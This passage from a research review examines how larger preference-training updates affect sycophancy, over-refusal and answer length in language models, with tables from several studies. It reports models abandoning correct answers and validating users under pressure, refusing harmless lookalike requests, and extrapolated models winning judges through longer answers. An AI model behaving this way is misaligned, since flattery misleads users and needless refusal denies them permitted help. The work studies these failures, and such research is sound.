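| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual flips | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreement with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

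Sycophancy increased in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks, Tülu 3 on one and SmolLM3 on none.

The averages can hide large changes in opposite directions. On the social benchmark's Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to be in the wrong, DPO made Olmo 3 validate the poster's feelings more often (74.0% to 87.6%) and avoid direct guidance more often (65.8% to 83.9%). It also made the model accept the poster's framing less often (87.7% to 70.5%). The summary score includes validation on these posts but leaves out the other two measures.

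In every case, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from pretraining and SFT. But the largest rise in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came from the reinforcement learning after DPO.

Yang and colleagues also compared the SFT and preference data, using a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user's opinions. Both kinds of data had similar average scores along this direction, and there was far more SFT data. But averages may not capture the effect of preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones on all three models. Yet factual flips fell in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, so scores along this direction seem to predict flipping poorly.

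### Why the results for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 differ

Blank and colleagues report that Olmo 3's flip rate rose 19 points after DPO, while Yang and colleagues report a rise of 3 points. The studies list the same released SFT and DPO checkpoints for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so different model versions don't explain the gap.

The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always include a specific wrong answer, sometimes backed by an invented expert or citation. The objections in Blank and colleagues' main test don't suggest another answer. In their additional test, where the objections do, DPO left Olmo 3's flip rate almost unchanged at about 97%. Both studies therefore find that DPO made little difference to Olmo 3 when the user supplies a wrong answer.

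Both studies also found that Tülu 3 flipped less after DPO. Blank and colleagues found that its flip rate fell from 71.4% to 61.2% with a named alternative, and also fell without one. Yang and colleagues found a drop of 5.8 points. Tülu 3 became more sycophantic only in its agreement with opinions, which Blank and colleagues did not test.

Other differences between the tests could also affect the size of the change:

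- Yang and colleagues used open-ended mathematics and medical questions, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. Blank and colleagues read a single letter.
- Half of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals come before the model has answered, as a note attached to the question. These test whether a model follows a suggestion more than whether it abandons an answer.
- Yang and colleagues tested each checkpoint on the questions that it had answered correctly itself, so the sets differ between checkpoints.

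No experiment has varied these choices one at a time on the same checkpoints, so their individual effects are unknown.

### Where sycophancy starts and whether it grows are different questions

Yang and colleagues found that SFT checkpoints are already sycophantic, while Blank and colleagues found that flips increase with more preference pairs. These findings are compatible because a model can be sycophantic before preference optimization and become more so during it. The idealized theory even requires some sycophancy to exist beforehand.

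Two studies from October 2026 trace where the behaviour starts. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, each going from a base model to its later versions. They separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose the model's own answer is $a$ and the user suggests $x$. The model's lead is

$$\text{gap}=\log p(a)-\log p(x),$$

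and the push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap.

For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20% has a log-probability gap of 1.1. If training changes these to 95% and 1%, the gap grows to 4.6. A suggestion that reduces the gap by 2 would change the model's answer before training but not after, even though it had the same influence both times.

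Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by roughly 2 to 20. The lead grew during DPO in both Olmo 2 and Tülu 3. A larger preference update could therefore lower the flip rate even if the model is still just as influenced by the user's claims.

Yao and colleagues found that base models already move towards a claim in the prompt, and move more when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Post-training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between pairs of suggestions, the same suggestion had the larger effect in both the base model and the released model trained from it.

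Giving up an answer in conversation appeared later. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did, even on answers held equally firmly. The behaviour was already present after SFT, and DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in Olmo 2. The Tülu 3 result agrees with the other two studies and shows that greater firmness doesn't fully explain the model's lower flip rate.

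Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each model a short moral story, a prewritten first verdict from the assistant and a reply in which the user disagreed. They measured how often the model changed the verdict after the disagreement, minus how often it did so after a neutral remark. This control is important for early checkpoints because they can change the verdict often even when the user doesn't disagree. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 did so after 46% of neutral remarks.

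In most lineages, models gave in to the user before any post-training. For Olmo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps when the developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points, up or down, between the base model and the final release.

This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. But a model may abandon a verdict that someone else wrote more readily than it abandons its own answer, and a moral verdict may be easier to change than a factual one. The two studies also tested mostly different base models. Some recent base models were trained on many instruction-style examples, which makes pretraining harder to distinguish from SFT.

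Huang and Cai also found that preference optimization can change which questions a model gives in on, even when its average rate of giving in hardly changes. They tried to predict which questions each released model was most sensitive to pressure on, after accounting for verdicts that checkpoints changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. For the models that went through SFT, the base model predicted poorly and the SFT checkpoint predicted better.

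Two models trained from the same base can respond very differently to disagreement. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the probability of changing it rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chat model.

The preference-stage checkpoint has an advantage in these predictions because it comes shortly before the final model and later training often changes little. The study also didn't vary the amount of preference optimization. Still, like the earlier worked example, it gives a reason to measure sycophancy on individual questions when testing larger updates.

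### Growth during reinforcement learning

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tracked sycophancy during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. A judge model scored the answers against a written rubric.

The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. With the help of another model, they wrote one rubric that emphasized each value and one that emphasized its opposite. None of the instructions for writing the rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it. For example, the rubric that emphasized social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about a fact.

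Inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting, was measured on a fixed set of about 3,300 prompts. The table shows how much more common it was, on average, in models trained to emphasize a value than in models trained on the opposite.

| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
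| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The difference kept growing, with no sign of levelling off, and was positive for all 20 values from step 250 onward. This is the closest match in reinforcement learning to Blank and colleagues' subset experiment, because the starting model and prompts stayed the same while training continued.

Part of the difference arose because suppressing the values made models less sycophantic than the neutral rubric did. At step 1,000, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the values emphasized, 37.9% with the neutral rubric and 36.9% with the values suppressed. More optimization therefore strengthened whichever tendency the rubric rewarded.

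The effect was small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had deliberately chosen values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that an apparently harmless reward can increase sycophancy as training continues, but not how often this happens in practice.

The same study examined whether human preferences push models towards agreement by comparing how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and by 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. It led by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries.

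People often preferred agreement because the user was right. The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Agreement then had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. More training on Chatbot Arena votes might therefore make a model validate such claims more often, while more training on Community Alignment might have little effect or make it validate them less often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on these preferences.

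## Does over-refusal increase with more preference optimization?

Preference optimization can raise or lower over-refusal, depending on how the training data treats harmless requests. In the best test of how the amount of data affects over-refusal, training on 30,000 safety preference pairs raised it by about 3 percentage points, and training on all 259,000 raised it by less than 1 additional point. Another team found that false refusals rose steeply once a model had moved far enough from its reference model, but did not publish the curve.

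Many studies of over-refusal use supervised safety tuning, which trains a model to imitate refusals of harmful requests. Their results are only partly relevant here because this method doesn't train on rejected answers, as preference optimization does.

### Correct labels can still spread refusal

In a safety preference pair, the prompt is usually a harmful request, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer complies. Developers can also add harmless requests, with a helpful answer as the chosen one and an over-refusal as the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers multilingual safety training, does this for DPO, preferably with over-refusals the model produced without being told to refuse.

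A short calculation shows how the two kinds of pair compete. Let $\ell(x)$ be the log-probability of refusing prompt $x$ minus the log-probability of answering it. Suppose the model takes one small DPO step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a harmful prompt $h$ whose chosen answer is a refusal. On a harmless prompt $s$, the step changes $\ell$ by about

$$\Delta \ell(s)\approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,K(s,h),\qquad K(s,h)=\nabla_\theta \ell(s)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(h),$$

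where $m$ is the preference margin on the harmful pair. If $K$ is positive, learning to refuse $h$ also makes the model more likely to refuse $s$. A step on a harmless prompt whose chosen answer is helpful has the opposite sign.

Suppose every label is correct, and $K$ is 0.6 between a harmless lookalike and each harmful prompt, and 1 between two harmless lookalikes. At the start of training, three harmful pairs and one harmless pair push towards refusing the lookalike with a net strength of $3\times0.6-1=0.8$. With one pair of each kind, the net push is −0.4, so the model becomes more willing to answer. The push towards refusal fades as the model learns the harmful pairs.

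### Similarity between harmful and harmless prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this spread in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They measured how often the models responded safely to harmful prompts and how often the models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench, a larger, machine-generated benchmark.

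| Model | Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 27% | 28% |
| | With lookalikes | 77% | 25% | 31% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 95% | 34% | 66% |
| | With lookalikes | 95% | 26% | 47% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 94% | 7% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 93% | 21% | 41% |
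| | With lookalikes | 91% | 16% | 41% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 91% | 7% | 15% |

With standard training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three models refused more than 20% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Across checkpoints of the smallest model, as it refused more harmful prompts, it answered far fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

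The tendency to refuse appeared early in training, even on requests with no suspicious wording. In the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." A benchmark that counts only actual refusals could miss this tendency because the model's most likely response is still an answer.

To explain the spread, Lu and colleagues measured the similarity between prompts using the gradients of the model's first output token, much like $K$ above. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes were highly similar throughout training. Standard fine-tuning barely changed this similarity, which suggests that the base model already treated the two kinds of prompt as related.

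The contrastive stage in the table tests this explanation by training the model, before safety tuning, to produce different internal activations for harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. Adding lookalikes with helpful answers to the tuning data instead reduced over-refusal less, and did not reduce it on every benchmark. Both methods used lookalikes from XSTest, so OR-Bench is the fairer test. The contrastive stage also reduced general ability somewhat, with Llama-3-8B's score on one science benchmark falling from 56% to 51%.

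*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a related imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful prompts aligned more closely with refusing a lookalike than with answering it. Training on harmful prompts can therefore make the model more likely to refuse lookalikes, even when the dataset also contains correctly answered ones. The calculation above suggests that DPO can spread refusal in the same way, but both studies used supervised training and did not test this.

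### Safety DPO with more preference pairs

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, come closest to testing how over-refusal changes with the amount of preference optimization. They pooled five safety datasets into 259,000 preference pairs and ran DPO on either the whole pool or subsets of 30,000 pairs. They started from released chat models that already refused some harmless prompts. In the table, attack success is the average success rate of harmful requests across four benchmarks, which include prompts designed to get around safety training.

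| Starting model | Preference pairs | Attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 25.4% | 12.8% |
| | 30,000, random | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| | 259,000 | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 38.5% | 21.8% |
| | 30,000, random | 30.8% | 24.4% |
| | 259,000 | 25.6% | 25.0% |

Increasing the Llama model's training data from 30,000 pairs to the whole pool cut attack success by almost 17 points and raised over-refusal by only 0.3 points, less than one of the 250 test prompts. The first 30,000 pairs raised over-refusal more, but still by only about eight prompts. The pattern was similar for Gemma.

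These results are evidence against over-refusal continuing to grow with more safety training. However, they come from only two dataset sizes, with apparently one run each, and Zhang and colleagues did not report KL divergence. They also gave one over-refusal figure to cover both random selection and another selection method, which makes the 30,000-pair rows less certain.

The choice of pairs seems to matter more than their number. One method used a language model to pick 30,000 pairs for quality and complexity. Training on them lowered over-refusal to 11.9% in Llama and 18.6% in Gemma, below each model's starting rate, and attack success also fell. But Llama 3.1 8B trained with this method complied with 31.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, up from 6.0%. A different selection method reduced attack success on the 8B model to zero on three other benchmarks, but the model refused 39% of WildJailbreak's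 harmless prompts.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an even larger effect from how preference pairs are selected. DPO made the model safer, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered appears to have fallen from 91.8% to 80.7%. With pairs selected by more standard sampling methods, safety reached 100%, but the model answered as few as 51.8% of the harmless prompts. The paper attributes this to severe overfitting.

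### KL divergence and longer training

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) provides the only direct evidence on how over-refusal changes with distance from the reference model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a mixture of general and safety preferences. For PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, they tuned the KL penalty to keep the KL divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that.

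This single remark in an appendix is what we would expect if over-refusal grows with distance. But without the refusal rates on either side of the limit, we can't tell how steeply over-refusal rose or whether refusal of harmful requests was still improving.

Their published results allow a rough comparison below the limit. They used the same reward model for PPO and for best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of about 1.8 from the SFT model. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of harmless requests refused, at a sampling temperature of 1.

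| Model | KL divergence | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 19.5% / 1.2% | 58.1% / 1.4% | 91.3% / 9.0% |
| Best-of-16 | about 1.8 | 8.0% / 1.5% | 45.3% / 1.5% | 73.9% / 0.4% |
| PPO | below 6 | 5.2% / 1.3% | 17.9% / 5.2% | 2.0% / 0.9% |

Harmful compliance fell at each step on all three datasets, while false refusals showed no consistent trend. False refusals rose to 5.2% on BeaverTails, but the rise disappeared at a temperature of 0.1, where PPO's rate was 0.9%. These datasets were not designed to collect harmless prompts that look harmful, so XSTest may show over-refusal that they miss. PPO and best-of-N can also change a model in different ways at the same KL divergence.

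Longer training doesn't necessarily change refusal much. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse attacks disguised as ordinary requests to use software tools. The model's strict refusal rate doubled whether training lasted 30 epochs (passes through the data) or 90. This result covers only refusals of attacks, so over-refusal could still have differed between the two runs.

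Training metrics can be even more misleading. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, describes a DPO run that separated refusals from compliant answers almost perfectly in the training pairs. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. A plot of over-refusal against the preference margin would have been flat because the training had not changed the model's refusals.

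None of these studies swept β while measuring both harmful compliance and false refusal.

### Earlier results on the amount of safety data

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that false refusals increased as the developers added safety data. With all the safety data, the rate was about 0.05% on ordinary helpful prompts but much higher on borderline ones. The paper acknowledges that the safety tuning sometimes "goes too far". Adding safety data also changed the ratio of safety to helpfulness data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of update size.

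*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that as safety data increases, the safety benefits eventually level off, while general capabilities tend to decline.

In supervised tuning, the content of the safety examples can affect over-refusal regardless of how many are used. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared examples that state a refusal, give only the reasons for one, or do both. Training on the reasons alone led to the fewest false refusals at 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raised the share of safety examples that include reflection on whether the request is safe, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. As the share rose, false refusals by Llama 2 7B fell steadily, with no loss of safety.

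### Turning refusal up inside the model

Researchers can also make a model refuse more without training it by using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 such vectors for different types of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as human. Each vector was the average activation on prompts of that type minus the average on harmless prompts.

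The paper tested the vectors on 100 harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and 100 harmless ones, which it should answer. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B at four steering strengths. The paper calls this strength α, but it is unrelated to the extrapolation factor. Each cell shows refusals of harmful prompts, then refusals of harmless ones.

| Type of refusal | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
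|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| Treating the model as human | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Range over all 11 types | 89–97% / 20–29% | 91–99% / 38–82% | 94–100% / 47–100% | 98–100% / 88–100% |

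Refusals of harmless prompts rose with steering strength for every type. Gemma already refused most harmful prompts at a strength of 10, so stronger steering mainly added over-refusal. With the general safety vector, going from 10 to 30 raised the refusal rate by 2 percentage points for harmful prompts and 34 for harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, which was steered more weakly, both rates rose while still below their limits. Without steering, it refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones. At a strength of 1, it refused 46–60% of harmful prompts and 30–34% of harmless ones, depending on which of the 11 vectors was used.

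Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 vectors produce nearly the same trade-off and mainly change how the model words its refusals. This holds at high strengths, where the model refuses almost everything, but at a strength of 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. Some vectors may need a higher strength for the same effect. It is hard to tell whether the underlying trade-offs differ, because refusals of harmful requests were already near 100%.

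The Gemma results also don't establish that steering at low strength reduces over-refusal. By design, the unsteered model had originally refused half the harmless prompts, so a rate of 20–29% looks like a large drop from 50%. But Llama's over-refusal rate was only 26% when it was retested without steering, and Gemma's unsteered rate may have shifted in the same way.

Steering experiments are only indirect evidence about training. Steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt, while training on harmful and harmless examples can teach a model to treat them differently. Steering strength also has no fixed relation to KL divergence or to the number of preference pairs. The results show that these models have an internal direction that raises refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. A preference update that moved activations mostly along that direction should have the same effect, but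 the results don't show that preference updates move activations this way.

Even with a steering vector, reducing harmful compliance need not increase over-refusal. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) first added an ordinary refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful compliance fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless prompts also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. They then optimized the vector to keep its effect on harmful prompts without changing responses to harmless ones. With the new vector, harmful compliance was 27.5% and the rate of full answers was 61.3%, both better than without steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the optimized vector only produced a compromise between no steering and the ordinary vector.

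### Can a larger update improve both sides?

The same reinforcement learning method can produce very different amounts of over-refusal when the reward changes. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that PPO with human safety data greatly improved safety but increased over-refusals by almost 14% in a human evaluation. The reward model trained on that data tended to give high rewards to over-refusals. Adding rewards based on explicit rules about when and how to refuse reduced over-refusals by 16% relative to the first PPO model. This fits the covariance condition, since the rules changed which answers earned high rewards.

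Results from supervised training also suggest that models can refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. *FalseReject* (2025) trained models on harmless prompts that seem dangerous, paired with answers that reason about the context. This reduced over-refusal in non-reasoning models. In reasoning models, which had been too willing to comply, it improved safety while leaving over-refusal scores nearly perfect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that larger models are better at telling borderline prompts from harmful ones, so they achieve a better balance between answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

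A larger update can therefore improve a model's trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal if it teaches the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes. If it mostly teaches a general tendency to refuse, the model should refuse more of both kinds of prompt until it refuses nearly all the harmful ones, and any further increase will be over-refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using the full dataset greatly reduced Llama's harmful compliance with almost no increase in over-refusal, so a larger update doesn't always worsen the trade-off.

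The evidence that over-refusal grows with update size is weaker than the evidence for length or sycophancy, which researchers measured at many more update sizes. The closest experiment on over-refusal used only two dataset sizes and found nearly identical rates at both. The one report of a steep rise with KL divergence gives no figures.

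## What happens to side effects when the update is extrapolated in the weights?

Weight extrapolation makes a preference update larger without more training. In experiments so far, it often seems to make answers longer, and length can keep growing after answer quality has peaked. Its effects on sycophancy and over-refusal appear untested.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, ExPO (model extrapolation), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. It computes $\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta$, where $\theta_0$ is the SFT weights, $\theta_1$ is the preference-trained weights, and $\Delta\theta=\theta_1-\theta_0$. With α = 0.3, the new model is 1.3 times as far from the SFT checkpoint as the trained one. To choose α, the researchers try several values, have each resulting model answer about 1,000 prompts, and keep the value with the highest average reward-model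 score.

The first version, from April 2024, gave only an intuitive explanation of why this works and left the theory to future work. The final version, published as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), derives the method from a first-order approximation.

### Why one factor scales wanted and unwanted changes together

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward of a model with weights $\theta$. For small α,

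$$J(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx J(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla J(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

If the dot product is positive, reward was still rising in the direction of $\Delta\theta$ when training stopped, so a small extrapolation raises it further.

The same argument works for any trait. Let $T(\theta)$ be the average answer length, the flip rate or the share of harmless requests refused. Including the next term gives

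$$T(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx T(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla T(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}\nabla^2T(\theta_1)\,\Delta\theta.$$

The trait increases if its gradient has a positive dot product with $\Delta\theta$ and decreases if the dot product is negative. While the first-order term dominates, doubling α doubles both the intended changes and the side effects, so lowering α to halve the added length also halves the added reward.

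This proportion no longer holds once the last term, curvature, is included. Suppose reward changes by $0.8\alpha-0.8\alpha^2$ and each unit of α adds 200 tokens to the average answer. Reward peaks at α = 0.5, with a gain of 0.2 and 100 extra tokens. Stopping at α = 0.4 keeps 96% of that gain and adds only 80 tokens. At α = 1 the gain is zero, but answers are 200 tokens longer.

The goal in ExPO is to find the extrapolation strength that maximizes reward. At that strength, extrapolating a little further no longer raises reward but may still lengthen answers. Extrapolating slightly less should therefore reduce side effects with only a small loss of reward, provided the reward curve is smooth and the side effect is still growing at that point.

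Some evidence suggests that models change smoothly along this line. Zheng and colleagues also interpolated between the SFT and preference-trained weights, using values of α between −1 and 0, and the resulting models usually had reward scores between those of the two originals. Interpolation gives a smaller update in the same direction, so a researcher could use one pair of checkpoints to measure a side effect at many update sizes.

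### Win rates before and after correcting for length

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to released chat models whose SFT checkpoints were also public. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the eight models in the first version, with and without length correction.

| Model | Raw win rate | Gain | Length-controlled win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.5% → 11.5% | 3.0 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 1.5 |
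| Tülu 2 13B | 11.2% → 15.6% | 4.4 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 2.1 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 16.0% → 23.0% | 7.0 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 4.5 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 8.4% → 10.6% | 2.2 | 10.3% → 13.6% | 3.3 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 11.0% → 11.1% | 0.1 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 0.8 |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 14.7% → 18.0% | 3.3 | 17.3% → 20.2% | 2.9 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 15.0% → 18.2% | 3.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 1.2 |
| Starling 7B beta | 26.6% → 29.6% | 3.0 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 0.6 |

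All eight models improved by both measures, but six gained less after the correction. The largest gap came in an expanded set of 12 models, where InternLM2-20B gained 10.1 points of raw win rate and only 2.4 after length control. (The expanded results put Tülu 2 70B's raw gain at 7.6 points instead of 7.0.)

The gap suggests that extrapolation made many of these models' answers longer and that the extra length raised their win rates with the judge. It doesn't show how much longer the answers became, because the same extra length can shift the win rate by different amounts, depending on how often the model was already winning.

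The gap also doesn't show that the extra text was padding, because the correction removes the advantage of useful length too. The two Zephyr models that gained more after the correction show that ExPO can raise a model's win rate without relying on length.

For 7 of the 12 models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried. Their reward might have kept rising at higher values, and their side effects might have grown too.

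### More training data can make extrapolation work less well

In controlled experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint, a version of Zephyr 7B, on different shares of UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 preference pairs. They ran DPO for one pass through each share with β = 0.01, then extrapolated from the result. The reward scores below come from the same prompts they used to choose α, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

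| Share of data | Best α | Reward before | Reward after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 | 4.79 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.59 | 5.82 | 2.23 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 | 1.71 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 | 0.15 |

The model trained on 20% of the data reached the highest reward after extrapolation (ExPO). Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.9% to 21.3%. The fully trained model scored 17.3% without ExPO and 20.2% with it.

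The factor α multiplies $\Delta\theta$, which is small after little training, so the same α can mean very different distances in two models. This helps explain why α varies more than eightyfold across the five best models. If the distance moved were proportional to the amount of data, these models would have moved as far as 0.6 to 1.3 full passes of training would take them, which is about a twofold range.

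The extrapolated models probably wrote longer answers. Correcting for length raised the 20% model's win rate before extrapolation (from 8.6% to 12.9%) but lowered it after extrapolation (from 22.7% to 21.3%), which suggests that its answers went from shorter than GPT-4's to longer. With ExPO, the 10% model beat the fully trained model on raw win rate (17.9% against 14.7%) but not after correcting for length (16.3% against 17.3%).

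The reward model used to choose α may not have captured part of this problem. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it gave the extrapolated 10% model a score of 6.57 and the extrapolated full-data model 6.52, but the 10% model's length-controlled win rate was almost 4 points lower than the full-data model's. Zheng and colleagues deliberately used a reward model that was not used in training or labeling, but a separate reward model can still have a common bias, such as a preference for long answers.

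### Why length grew so quickly in some runs

The 40% model's answers became much longer at very small values of α, with little gain in reward. The same thing happened when the model was trained on 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or for more epochs. These changes improved the model somewhat before extrapolation but lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that with more training the model learns shortcuts in the preference data, so $\Delta\theta$ points more towards length and less towards what people want. In UltraFeedback, preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. The best extrapolated models typically wrote 500 to 600 tokens, well above both averages. Park and colleagues saw models trained with ordinary DPO similarly exceed the answer lengths in their training data.

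Part of the effect may arise because α measures the step as a multiple of $\Delta\theta$. A higher learning rate, more epochs or more data should produce a larger $\Delta\theta$, so even a small α can be a large step. The 40% model would therefore show a steeper rise in length per unit of α even if length depended only on distance from the SFT checkpoint. Its small reward gain could also mean that it was already near its peak, where curvature left little room for improvement.

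Units alone can't explain why the 40% model peaked at 5.80 and the 20% model at 6.08, because if both updates pointed in the same direction, extrapolating them would lead to the same peak. The best models' responses were also broadly similar in length, so the 40% model seems to have received somewhat less reward for a similar amount of text. This modestly supports the authors' view that the direction got worse.

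A worse update direction doesn't necessarily make responses longer, though. Noise from training could also have lowered the peak. Park and colleagues found that most of the growth in length came early in one DPO run, which fits poorly with the idea that longer training teaches a model to write more. The model also seems to have been trained only once on each data share, so variation between runs could account for part of the 0.28-point difference.

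Plotting length against reward or KL divergence instead of α would help separate these explanations. If the 40% model wrote longer responses at the same KL divergence, that would suggest its update differed in direction.

### Other abilities move too

Zheng and colleagues also ran the 12 extrapolated models on six standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by less than 1 point in every model. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose in all 12, by up to 4.7 points.

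GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showed much larger changes in both directions. Six models improved and six got worse.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B beta | 11.4% | 27.3% |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 67.3% | 59.6% |

Llama 3 lost 7.7 points at the α that maximized its reward on chat prompts. Researchers call a loss of ability during preference training an alignment tax, and extrapolation can amplify it. The reward model never scored Llama 3 on the problems where it lost points, so choosing α by reward could not take this loss into account. Sycophancy and over-refusal could grow unnoticed in the same way.

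The TruthfulQA gains are some evidence against a general decline in honesty, but they provide little evidence about sycophancy, because a model can reject a common misconception in a neutral question and still give in when a user insists on it.

### Pairs of models for which extrapolation fails

ExPO needs a model that someone trained directly from the other checkpoint, and it needs that training to have moved the model towards better answers. Zheng and colleagues tried four other kinds of pair, with α from 0.1 to 0.5:

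- Extrapolating from a base model through its SFT version made the model worse.
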